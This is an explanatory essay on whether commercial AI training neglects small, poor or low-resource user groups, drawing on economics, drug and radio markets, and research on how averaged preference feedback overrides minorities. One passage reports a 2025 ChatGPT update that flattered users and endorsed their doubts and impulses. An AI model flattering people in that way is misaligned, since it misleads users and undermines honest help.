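# Whether commercial AI training neglects small user groups, and which incentives could correct it

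## How AI companies decide whose needs to train for

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and earn money from them through subscriptions, usage fees or advertising. The same model usually serves everyone, including a programmer in California, a farmer in Bihar and a person whose speech has been slurred since a stroke. A model that works well for one of them may work badly for another, and improving it costs money, so each company has to choose whose needs to train for. Small or poor groups bring in little revenue, so companies may neglect them even when improving the model for them would be worthwhile. Drug makers have long faced the same choice over medicines for rare and tropical diseases, and governments and donors have tried several ways to encourage the development of these medicines.

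### From raw text to a product

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets at random. In pretraining, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model while an algorithm adjusts these numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes billions or trillions of examples, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and weeks or months. Before pretraining, people have to collect the data and clean it by removing duplicates and harmful material. They can also adjust how well the data represents different topics and languages.

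Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is awkward to use. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete. Asked to explain photosynthesis, it might add more exam questions instead of answering.

Post-training, the later stage, turns the base model into an assistant. The developer first trains it on example conversations that pair a request with a good answer. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some scores come from automatic checks, such as whether code runs. Others come from people's preferences between answers, often through a reward model (a second model trained on those preferences to do the scoring). Bengio and colleagues describe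 post-training as needing a moderate amount of computing and a lot of labor, although artificially generated data is reducing the labor.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company combines many reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules of behavior, and whether users like it. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape how the finished model behaves. The company therefore has to decide how much user satisfaction should count, and it can count only the satisfaction of users whose reactions it collects.

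### Where a company chooses between users

The most visible choice companies make is which training data to collect. When it opened an office in Bengaluru, Anthropic (2026) said it had begun a company-wide effort six months earlier to assemble better training data in ten of India's most widely spoken languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and Urdu. India was by then the second-largest market for Claude.ai, and Anthropic's annualized revenue there had doubled since October 2025. Anthropic did not give revenue as its reason, and a charity trying to reach as many people as possible might well have picked the same languages. OpenAI was more explicit about its reasons when it introduced a test of Indian languages and culture. *Introducing IndQA* (2025) calls India "an obvious starting point" because about a billion people there do not use English as their primary language, it has 22 official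 languages, and it is ChatGPT's second-largest market.

A company also decides whose ratings to collect. Anthropic hires workers through data-work platforms for tasks that include choosing between answers, according to the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the technical document that accompanies a model's release). The passage about these workers gives no breakdown by country or language. Sometimes raters are chosen for convenience. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected some 23,000 judgments about which action was preferable in various situations, mostly from raters in the United States and the United Kingdom because raters were available there. Answers were much the same across the demographic groups recorded within that pool, which is mildly reassuring about those groups but weak evidence about people in other countries.

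Companies can recruit raters from a wider range of groups. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset built from raters in several countries, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. Asking an AI judge to answer as if it belonged to a particular group would be cheaper. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested this on three English-language rating tasks and found that the instruction improved results for groups the judges already favored and worsened them for the rest. On this evidence, a company that wants a neglected group's opinion still has to find its members and pay them.

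Another factor is the tests a company uses to track its progress. The Fable 5.1 system card covers more than thirty tests of ability, including software engineering, legal work, office documents and business workflows. Two of them measure performance across human languages, and the card reports both as averages. On the larger, a multiple-choice exam in 42 languages, the model scored 94.0%, against 93.6% for its predecessor. Such an average can hide a large drop in a single language. If the new model had scored ten points lower in Yoruba alone, the average would have fallen by about a quarter of a point and still shown an improvement. However, Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* lists separate scores for fifteen languages, including Yoruba.

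Finally, companies decide which faults they must fix before release. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and launched the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update three days later, and has since committed to treating such behavior as grounds for blocking a launch.

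That fault affected users in general, so people noticed it quickly. A fault that affected only one user in a thousand would probably last longer, because the user trial relied on totals: thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. Unless somebody has built a test for that group, few of its members will appear in the trial and their complaints will barely change the totals.

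### Fixed cost and marginal cost

A fixed cost is one that a company pays once, however many users benefit. Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more user. AI companies spend heavily on both. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and about $2.7 billion on computing to answer users' requests, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Spending has since grown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

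The training run that produces the released model is only part of the fixed cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point to the experiments, synthetic data generation and unreleased models that come before it. Companies also pay for human data, and ddkang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated from 2024 figures that high-quality human data for post-training cost more than the additional computing used with it. The estimate rests partly on guesses at the revenue of data-labeling firms, and cheaper synthetic data may have changed the comparison since.

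Most of the cost of improving a model for one group is fixed. For its Indian test, OpenAI worked with 261 experts, who wrote and reviewed 2,278 questions in 12 languages, with an ideal answer and grading criteria for each question. That work costs the same whether ten thousand people or fifty million later ask ChatGPT questions in Telugu. The same is true of recording speech, writing example conversations or hiring raters. A $2 million improvement costs two cents per person for a group of 100 million and $100 per person for a group of 20,000.

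Some of the cost does rise with use. Companies usually bill for access by the token, a fragment of a word, and some languages need more tokens than English to express the same content. Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat writing for the policy institute CEPA, describes this "token tax", which makes answers in those languages slower and more expensive. Part of the fixed cost also recurs when a company updates its model. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, each with fresh post-training, and it suspects that the flattery arose from changes that had each looked beneficial alone. A dataset made for one group can be reused, but someone has to check at every update that the improvement has survived.

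### Small, poor or hard to serve

AI companies may serve a group badly because it is small. A voice assistant may mishear most of what someone says if their speech is atypical, for instance after a stroke or because of cerebral palsy. Many people with atypical speech live in rich countries and would gladly pay for an assistant that understood them. But they are a small share of any company's customers, and their speech differs by condition, so recordings that help some of them may do little for others.

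Other groups are very large but can pay little. Most of the roughly 170 million people in Bangladesh speak Bengali, which has a long written tradition, but a typical Bangladeshi has far less to spend on software than a typical American. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* reports that almost 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users live outside the United States and Canada. As a guide to what they might be worth to advertisers, it cites the image-sharing service Pinterest, whose average revenue per user is $7.64 in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere. Pinterest is a different business, so this ratio of about 36 to 1 is only a rough indication for chatbots. The imbalance may well grow, since OpenAI's own *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that use has risen fastest, in relative terms, in less developed countries.

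A large group can still bring in substantial revenue even if each person pays little. India had more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users by February 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), and the company sells a cheaper plan there for around $5 a month. Because India has so many potential customers, both OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for them and investing accordingly in language data and tests. Speakers of a less widespread language, at the same income, don't give companies the same commercial reason to invest.

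A group may also be hard to serve because little training data exists for it. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) gives Swahili and Burmese as examples of low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech to train on even when millions of people speak them. The text that does exist is often of poor quality and unrepresentative of how people live and talk. Scarcity raises the fixed cost, since a developer must commission data it could otherwise have gathered from the web. Scarcity often coincides with poverty, but not always. Speakers of Swiss German are among the richest people in the world, but they do most of their formal writing in standard German, so there is little text in their own dialects.

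If a group is small, the company has few users over whom to spread the fixed cost of training. If its members are poor, the benefit to them doesn't turn into income for the company, and if their language is rarely written, the work itself costs more. Many groups face two or all three of these obstacles.

In medicine, which has the same split between small markets and poor ones, having few customers has been less of a handicap than having poor ones. *Priority review vouchers for tropical diseases* (Gosnell, Hu and colleagues, 2023) contrasts treatments for rare childhood diseases, which have few patients but may command very high prices, with treatments for tropical diseases, which have many patients with little money. It cites an estimate by Bialas and colleagues that the rare-disease drug is more profitable. This is partly because a child with a rare disease may take a drug indefinitely,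 and will live longer and keep taking it if it works. Treatment for a tropical infection is often short, and by curing people it can slow the spread of the disease and shrink its own market.

### When a gap in quality amounts to neglect

A difference in quality between user groups does not prove that a company has neglected one of them. According to Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5, one of its smaller models, reaches 87.0% of its English score when the questions are in Yoruba, while the larger Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5%. Yoruba speakers who use Haiku therefore get a worse product than English speakers do. Whether anyone should have spent money on closing that gap depends on what it would have cost and how much good it would have done.

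Neglect, in the sense that matters here, means leaving out an improvement whose value to the group exceeds its cost, because the developer cannot earn that value back. Suppose that an improvement has a fixed cost *F* and helps *N* people. Let *v* be its value to each of them and *r* the extra income it brings the developer per person, both after subtracting any added cost of serving them. The improvement is worth making if *N* × *v* is greater than *F*. A developer who looks only at profit will make it if *N* × *r* is greater than *F*. Neglect is the case in between:

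*N* × *r* < *F* < *N* × *v*

Suppose an improvement costs $2 million. If it helps 20,000 people and is worth $60 to each, the total benefit is $1.2 million, less than the cost, so leaving it out isn't neglect, however large the gap in quality. If it is worth $500 to each of them, the benefit is $10 million. But if the developer can collect only $50 per person, it earns $1 million and drops the project, neglecting a small group. If the improvement instead helps 50 million poor users who each gain $1 in value and bring in two cents, the benefit is $50 million and the income is again $1 million. A developer that drops the project in this case neglects a low-revenue group.

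Schlaepfer argues in his CEPA article that market forces have failed speakers of low-resource languages and are unlikely to do better. Yet even he calls large investment in thousands of languages unrealistic and wants criteria for choosing among them. Tests can also miss neglect if a group would benefit greatly from something nobody has thought to measure.

The value term in the inequality, *v*, is hard to measure. Economists often measure value by what people are willing to pay, but a farmer living on two dollars a day can't pay much for anything, so by that measure most neglect of the poor wouldn't count as neglect. Health researchers avoid this problem by measuring illness and early death instead of money. Gosnell and colleagues quote an estimate that neglected diseases account for 12% of the world's burden of ill health but barely 1% of research and development. AI has no comparable measure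 of what a better answer in Yoruba is worth to the person who asked, so any claim that low-revenue groups are neglected depends partly on a judgment about need.

### What people disagree about

Where AI companies neglect a group of users, a government or donor can try to correct this in two broad ways. Push funding, such as a grant to record Yoruba speech, pays for work in advance, whether or not it succeeds. A pull incentive pays only when someone delivers a specified result, such as a model that reaches a set accuracy in Yoruba. Governments and donors have tried pull incentives on a large scale in medicine, including the US Orphan Drug Act, advance market commitments and priority review vouchers.

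People disagree about whether commercial training neglects small and low-revenue groups at all. Fixed costs give one reason to expect neglect, and the practice of averaging everyone's feedback gives another. But each new generation of models may improve service for these groups anyway, as a by-product of work aimed at richer customers. People also disagree about whether the remedy should be to pay for results, fund the work directly, or require companies to provide the service. The first dispute affects the second, because if general progress would close a gap within a year or two, a reward for closing it would mostly pay companies for what they were about to do. The remedy would then look successful but would have changed very little.

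## The case that markets underserve small and poor groups

The economic case for neglect starts from how AI companies earn their money. A company usually charges the same price for a plan whoever buys it, so if it improves the model for one group it can't send that group a bill for the work. It gains only if people who would otherwise have left decide to stay, or if new people join. Leaving newcomers aside, a company that looks only at profit will make the improvement if:

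users × yearly margin per user × added retention > fixed cost

The margin is a user's yearly revenue minus the cost of serving them. Added retention is the share of the group that stays because of the improvement. Their product is the extra income per person, or *r* in the earlier inequality.

### A $2 million improvement

If a company spends $2 million on an improvement that raises retention by one percentage point in a group of 50 million users, it keeps 500,000 of them. At a margin of $20 per user per year, they bring in $10 million a year, five times the cost. In a group of 2 million users with a yearly margin of $2 each, the same gain keeps 20,000 users and earns $40,000 a year, so the company would need fifty years to recover its money. The whole group brings in only $4 million a year, so to break even within a year the improvement would have to keep half of them from leaving.

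Suppose the improvement is worth $3 a year to each of the 2 million, for a total benefit of $6 million a year. The first year's benefit alone is three times the cost, but the company collects less than 1% of it, which is neglect in the sense defined earlier.

The conclusion changes as the benefit gets smaller. At $1 each, the first year's benefit only just covers the cost. At 50 cents, the improvement has to last two years to break even, which is far from certain when companies replace their models so often. At 5 cents, it would have to last twenty years, and leaving the group unserved is the efficient choice because the $2 million would do more good elsewhere. The company turns the project down in all of these cases, so an outsider can't tell from the refusal alone whether it neglected anyone.

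The company could sell the improvement separately. If 2 million people would each pay $3 for it, an add-on at $2 would bring in up to $4 million. That could work for a small group with money, as high prices do for rare-disease drugs, but not for people who can't pay. The argument that markets underserve some groups is therefore stronger for low-revenue groups than for small ones.

### Quality for the customer who might leave

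Charging everyone one price causes a further problem, which the economist Michael Spence analyzed long before chatbots. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, considered a monopoly that chooses both the price and the quality of its product. When it raises quality a little, it can raise the price only by as much as its marginal customer will accept, meaning the customer who is close to giving the product up. Its gain is:

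number of customers × value of the improvement to the marginal customer

The gain to customers as a whole is:

number of customers × average value of the improvement

Prices don't show how much an improvement to a product matters to people who would buy it anyway. If those buyers value the improvement more than the marginal customer does, the company provides too little quality.

A voice assistant might cost $20 a month and have 1,000 subscribers, 100 of whom have atypical speech. Better recognition of their speech would be worth $15 a month to each of them, but they depend on the assistant and would keep paying even without the improvement. The other 900 would gain nothing. If the company raised its price by $15, it would lose many of the 900, and if it kept the price the same, it would earn nothing extra from an improvement worth $1,500 a month to its customers.

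Spence's argument also implies that a company will spend too much on pleasing the customers most likely to leave if those customers care more about quality than loyal ones do. Programmers who can switch easily between coding assistants may be such customers. Spence was writing about a monopoly, whereas several AI companies compete. A rival might try to win over the 100 dissatisfied subscribers, but it would have to recover the same fixed cost from them.

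Companies have even less reason to worry about losing users who speak several languages. Odunayo Ogundepo, who worked on AfroBench, a test of language models in 64 African languages, discussed its results in O'Sullivan's (2025) article *How AI's Failure on Linguistic Diversity is Deepening Global Inequality*. He suggested that supporting local languages may seem less urgent because many Africans already speak English, French or Portuguese. Someone who gets a poor answer in Yoruba can ask again in English and remain a customer. Better Yoruba support is also worth less to that person than to someone who speaks only Yoruba, so part of the lower spending on local languages is justified. The people who need that support most may not be customers yet, and a company that studies only its existing users would miss them.

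### Depending on others with the same tastes

When products have fixed costs, what a person can buy depends on how many others want the same thing. In *Preference Externalities*, Waldfogel (1999) gives the example of someone in Fargo, North Dakota, who will find an Afghan restaurant only if enough of their neighbors also want Afghan food. He calls this effect a preference externality. It helps people whose tastes are common in their area and does little for everyone else.

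The arrival of people with different tastes can even leave a small group worse off. In a simplified version of one of Waldfogel's examples, a fruit shop needs ten customers to survive. Five people will eat only apples, and five prefer bananas but will settle for apples, so an apple shop can stay open. Then five people arrive who eat only bananas. A banana shop can now attract ten customers, so the apple shop loses half its customers and closes, and the five apple eaters have nowhere to buy fruit they will eat.

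Waldfogel tested the idea on radio, where nearly all costs are fixed, using 1997 data from 246 local American markets. Black and white listeners had very different tastes. Stations with formats aimed at black listeners attracted 61% of black listening but only about 3% of white listening. Across cities, an additional million black residents was associated with about seven more of these stations, while an additional million white residents was associated with slightly fewer. A black listener's choice of stations therefore depended on how many other black people lived nearby.

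Radio is only partly comparable to AI, because a station broadcasts one program at a time, while a single model can answer in a hundred languages. A company can therefore add Yoruba without removing Hindi. But someone still has to pay for the data, just as someone has to pay for a radio program, and that is worthwhile only if the group of customers is large enough.

A minority can have fewer radio stations without being badly treated, since each of its stations costs money to run and serves fewer people. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, explain how to tell when a minority is badly treated. Suppose a city has 1,000 people with one taste in radio and 500 with another. The first station for either group attracts a quarter of that group, the second attracts another eighth, the third another sixteenth, and so on.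 Each station costs $100 to run, earns $1 per listener and splits the group's audience equally with its rivals. The larger group ends up with four stations and the smaller with one.

The fourth station for the larger group adds only about 31 listeners, because it takes most of its audience from the other three. A second station for the smaller group would add about 62, but nobody opens it, because two stations sharing about 188 listeners would each lose money. Spending the same $100 on the smaller group instead would reach twice as many new listeners. This happens because a station earns money from listeners it takes from rivals as well as from new listeners, and the larger group has more listeners to take.

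In 2005, Berry and colleagues studied real radio markets and estimated that a planner would have to care two to three times as much about white listeners as about black ones to choose the stations the market had produced. The ratio for non-Hispanic over Hispanic listeners was one and a half to two. These figures depend on their model of how listeners choose between stations, and they count listeners without measuring how much each one enjoys the program. Still, they are much better evidence of neglect than a count of stations. AI companies could easily fall into the same pattern, with several paying for nearly identical improvements to win each other's business customers while none makes the first good product for a smaller group.

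Advertising can add to the problem. *Race and radio* (2001) points out that a format with a small audience may be worth more to its listeners than it costs but still not earn enough from advertisers to survive. Advertisers pay to reach people, so a listener who loves a program is worth no more to them than one who leaves it on in the background. A chatbot funded by advertising would have the same weakness.

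### Drug research follows revenue

Medicine offers more direct evidence that companies aim their research at large markets. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a good new drug enlarges its own market. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, dealt with this by using changes in the age makeup of the American population. They sorted drugs into 33 categories and used 1990s survey data to estimate how much people of each age spent on each category. Holding those spending patterns fixed, they calculated how the potential market for each category changed between 1970 and 2000 as each age group's income rose or fell. When the baby boomers reached middle age, for example, the market for drugs used by middle-aged people expanded, regardless of what new drugs were being developed.

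When the potential market for a category of drugs grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs approved rose by about 4%. The rise was about 6% when generics, which are copies of existing drugs, were included.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues found a much weaker response in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2014). They used sales data from 14 countries for 1997 to 2007 and counted only drugs with a new active ingredient. To isolate the effect of revenue on research, they used only the part of revenue they could predict from population, deaths from the relevant diseases and national income. A market with 10% more expected revenue got about 2.3% more new drugs, an elasticity of 0.23. On average, each additional drug required another $2.5 billion in revenue.

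Much of the difference between the estimates of 4 and 0.23 comes from how each team measured the market. Acemoglu and Linn's measure of the potential market leaves out changes in how much medicine each person uses. In a second set of data, they found that when the potential market grew by 1%, actual spending grew by about 4%. A 1% rise in actual spending therefore corresponds to roughly 1% more new drugs, an elasticity of about 1.

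That still leaves a gap between 1 and 0.23. Dubois and colleagues suggest that profit margins may be higher in the United States, the only country that most earlier work studied. They also argue that a growing market attracts rivals who push prices down, and that the easiest discoveries run out. In their simple model, quadrupling potential demand only doubles the number of drugs. A difference in what the two teams counted as a new drug probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because Acemoglu and Linn found a response of 4% to 6% even for drugs with new active ingredients.

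The choice between these estimates matters a good deal for small markets. A market with a tenth of the revenue gets a tenth as many new drugs if their number rises in proportion to revenue, but nearly 60% as many if the elasticity is 0.23. Neither estimate really supports extrapolating that far. Acemoglu and Linn also left out drugs for rare diseases, partly because these get special legal incentives, so their result comes from markets larger than the ones at issue here.

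Revenue may also influence some stages of research more than others. In *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins studied the decade after Medicare Part D began subsidizing prescription drugs for elderly and disabled Americans. They found that the larger market had no causal effect on biomedical research, the scientific work that drug development draws on. But an earlier study, described by Dubois and colleagues, found that the same program led companies to start many more early clinical trials. If AI development works similarly, revenue will influence which data a company buys for post-training more than it influences basic research into how models learn.

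None of this proves neglect, because a larger market usually contains more people to help, and research ought to follow market size to some extent. Dubois and colleagues warn against inferring patients' welfare from the number of new drugs. The concern is greatest where revenue is a poor guide to need, as it is for tropical diseases.

### Data that also helps rivals

A company that pays to collect language data may not keep everything the resulting improvement earns. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* explains that data is nonrival: one organization can use it without leaving less for others. Sharing it widely is therefore good for speakers, who can then choose among many services. But a company that shares the data it paid for also improves its competitors' products. Each company would therefore rather wait for another to pay, which economists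 call a free-rider problem.

Suppose a set of recordings in one language costs $2 million to make and would earn three companies $1 million each. Together they would gain $3 million, so the recordings are worth making, but none of them will pay for the work alone. A company would make the recordings if it could earn enough by keeping them to itself and winning its rivals' customers. But speakers would then have only one good service, and any rival that wanted to catch up would have to pay for the same work again.

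Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit that supports pregnant women and newborns, adapted its service using more than a million of its own real questions and answers. The Center for Global Development says organizations usually collect such data for internal use, and even when they share it, they have seldom checked it well enough for others to rely on. It adds that data on one subject tends to improve a model's answers on others, so conversations about farming can help with questions about health. This increases the benefit the collector can't capture. The Center wants a market that pays people for contributing such data, partly because it thinks some poor communities may never bring companies much revenue.

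The free-rider problem is less serious for a language such as Hindi, where one company can expect to earn back the cost of the data by itself. It matters most when only the combined earnings of all the companies would cover that cost.

### When other firms sell the product

Many people use AI through another firm, such as a bank or travel agency that has built a chatbot on an AI company's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to study how this affects the AI company's incentives. In the game, the company first decides how much to spend on training its model to behave safely, then bargains with each firm separately over an access fee. Each firm decides how much safety training of its own to add, and finally the firms compete for customers.

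Mistakes cost the firms money in this model, for instance when a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice. The provider's safety training lowers that cost for all the firms, but the provider benefits only through higher fees, which depend on its bargaining power. With a flat subscription, a provider with half the bargaining power gets about half of what access to the AI is worth to each firm. It wouldn't invest $2 million in training worth $3 million to the firms, because it would earn only about $1.5 million from it. Charging by the token, which is common for AI models, weakens the incentive further in Tsoy's model.

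Where the provider spends too little, the firms would be better off if they all paid it to do more, but they don't because each bargains alone. Competition, by contrast, generally leads the firms themselves to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A larger market never reduces investment in the model and often increases it.

Tsoy's model covers only safety and assumes all firms are alike, but the reasoning about fees would apply equally to language. A hospital, a bank and an advice service for farmers could all offer a better product if a provider improved its model's Swahili, but the provider would collect only part of what each gained.

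### Dividing accuracy between two groups

A developer also has to divide its effort among people who use the same product. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models a company that sells doctors a tool for choosing between two treatments. The company earns a fixed fee each time a doctor uses the tool, and it chooses how accurate the tool will be for each of two groups of patients. The disadvantaged group is no larger than the other and often smaller, and improving accuracy for it costs more because there is less data on its members.

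If doctors face no legal liability for unequal results, the company's most profitable accuracy for a group is:

½ + *s* × *f* / *k*

Here *s* is the group's size relative to the larger group, and *k* measures how costly its accuracy is to improve. The ½ is the accuracy of a coin toss. Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time for the larger group, 40 points better than chance. If the smaller group is 80% as large and its accuracy costs 1.6 times as much to improve, the company gives it half of that 40-point advantage, so the tool is right 70% of the time for the smaller group.

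The 20-point gap isn't all neglect, since a health service that cared equally about every patient might also accept lower accuracy where improving it costs more and helps fewer people. The problem is that the company earns the same fee however much a correct treatment is worth to the patient. If it is worth far more than the fee, the company will spend too little on both groups.

Luan and colleagues then consider a rule that requires equal accuracy. In the same example, the company would choose about 78% for everyone, so the disadvantaged group gains eight points and the better-served group loses twelve. The better-served group loses accuracy because the company can't improve accuracy for one group without paying for the same improvement in the other. Each additional point therefore costs more, and the company stops improving accuracy sooner.

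The rule can even leave both groups worse off when liability is low and the fee is in a middle range. In the model, both the AI company and the doctor may receive money when the doctor uses the tool. When the tool becomes more accurate for disadvantaged patients, doctors use it for more of them, including some for whom it adds little but who still bear a cost, such as a copayment. The harm from this overuse can outweigh the benefit of better accuracy for the disadvantaged group as a whole. If doctors have no private incentive to use the tool, the disadvantaged group gains from the rule and only the better-served group loses.

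## The case that training on averaged feedback overrides minorities

A company can serve a minority badly without deciding that the minority isn't worth the money. It may ask people from every group for their opinions, count each opinion equally, and still produce a model that suits only the majority, because post-training reduces everyone's choices to one score.

### From choices to a single score

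A rater usually sees two answers to the same request and picks one. The choice shows which answer the rater prefers, but not how strongly. Once the developer has trained the reward model on many such choices, it can score answers that no person has rated. The usual link between choices and scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then:

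probability that a rater chooses A = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

Here exp(*a*) means the number *e*, about 2.72, raised to the power *a*. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. With only two answers, the best fit puts A ahead of B by:

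ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)

Suppose 80 out of 100 raters mildly prefer answer A, which is worth 1 to each of them, and 20 strongly prefer answer B, which is worth 10 to each. Each rater gets nothing from the other answer. If they all pick the answer they prefer, A leads by ln(80/20), or about 1.39 points, even though A would give the group a total benefit of 80 and B would give it 200.

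Reinforcement learning then steers the model towards high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. If the model was at first equally likely to give either answer, a strong penalty might leave it giving A 80% of the time. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, the odds in favor of A rise to about a million to one. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that without the penalty, the model always gives the majority's preferred answer, however small the majority. If 51% of people prefer A, the model always gives A, until two people in a hundred change their minds and it always gives B.

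Collecting more choices of the same kind wouldn't help. If B were worth only 1 to each of the 20 people who prefer it, the raters would make the same choices, but A would be the better answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that identical comparisons can come from populations with very different interests. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can reliably rank answers by average benefit without information about which choices came from the same person or the same kind of person.

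*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) explains that inconsistent raters reveal a little more about how strongly they feel. Someone who barely prefers A will sometimes pick B, while someone who strongly prefers B will almost never pick A. If each rater in the example followed the Bradley-Terry formula with their own values as the scores, A would still win, but with about 58% of comparisons instead of 80%. B would need support from about 32% of raters to overtake A, even though it gives more total benefit once its supporters exceed 9%. Nobody can choose B more than 100% of the time, so a rater for whom B is worth 10 looks almost the same as one for whom it is worth 5.

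When there are more than two answers, the winner may be one that nobody likes much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each give more benefit on average, but the medium summary wins more comparisons because it is nobody's last choice. The result can also depend on which alternatives the raters see. Shirali and colleagues used estimated preferences from 1,519 opinion-survey questions and found that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking of options in 20% of cases and the top choice in 9%.

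Averaging feedback overrides minorities most directly when their requests resemble the majority's. A reward model scores an answer together with the request, so English speakers don't simply outvote Yoruba speakers on how to answer a question in Yoruba. But a user in Lagos and a user in Ohio may both ask in English what a wedding looks like. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives this as an example of a question that models answer with Western customs.

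### When the minority shrinks

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, were among the first to analyze the problem mathematically. The title refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for the training described above. Their "impossibility result" compares the model a group gets from a single reward model with the model it would get if the developer trained for that group alone. The group's loss is at least:

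constant × distinctiveness × (1 − group's share of the raters)

Distinctiveness measures how far the group's preferences differ from everyone else's. A small group with unusual preferences therefore has the largest guaranteed loss. The theorem doesn't prove neglect by itself, because no single answer can be ideal for two groups that want opposite things.

Chakraborty and colleagues also ran an experiment that is more telling because the two groups' wishes were compatible. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews. In 80% of the preference data the better review was the more positive one, and in the other 20% it was the shorter one. A review can easily be both, but the trained model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. A model trained with the researchers' alternative method wrote reviews that were positive and short.

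In a second experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used the larger model GPT-4 to simulate human raters from two groups with different tastes. They varied the ratio between the groups and measured how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's choices. The last column below shows the average of the two results, weighted by group size.

| Majority : minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Weighted average |
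|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At a ratio of 10 to 1, the reward model was wrong about the minority more often than random guessing would be, so training on its scores would tend to push the language model away from what the minority wanted. The weighted average hides this because it is almost the same at 10 to 1 as at 1 to 1. An average across languages can hide the same kind of problem.

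The finished models followed the same pattern. For three pairs of groups, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers with those it gave before this training, judging by each group's tastes. When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the trained model won only 45% to 46% of comparisons by the minority's tastes in all three pairs, so the minority might have been better off without the training. They used only 50 prompts, so any one of these results could be chance. The groups were also simulated and had sharply different tastes, which makes the problem look clearer than it would be among real users.

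### Living with someone else's default

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) presents a mathematical model of how people choose to use AI. It assumes that the AI does the task competently and that users differ only in taste. Without further instructions, the AI produces an answer that suits the average user. Each user can accept that answer, spend effort explaining what they want, such as a shorter review, or do the task without AI.

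People with common tastes accept the default, those with less common tastes write longer instructions, and those with the most unusual tastes find it easier to work alone. The finished work ends up furthest from what people wanted when their tastes differ noticeably from the default, but not by enough to make working alone worthwhile.

Castro and colleagues then considered an AI whose training under-represents unusual preferences. In their model, users with those preferences bear almost all of the loss, because the AI becomes harder to steer towards what they want. The majority barely gains, since it would have accepted the default anyway. If everyone uses the AI, giving unusual preferences slightly more weight than their share of users justifies can even raise total benefit.

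The problem can also get worse over time. If a company trains its next model on work that people produced with the current one, the new model's defaults will reflect a narrower range of tastes, and users will have to work harder to steer it. People who work without AI slow this narrowing because their writing adds variety to the training data.

### How much people's wishes differ

People's preferences for how AI behaves vary widely. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) re-analyzed PRISM, a survey in which 1,500 people described in their own words how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other quality reached a quarter. For example, 23% asked for warmth or kindness, 22% for politeness, and 12% for answers adapted to the person or situation.

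People wanted opposite things on some matters. About 15% mentioned whether AI should seem human, and 57% of them were in favor, 33% were against and the rest had mixed feelings. About 11% mentioned restrictions on what AI will say, with 65% of them in favor and 23% against. Among those who asked for truth, some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. Many people also attached conditions, such as "unless explicitly requested by the user", which they can't express by choosing between two answers.

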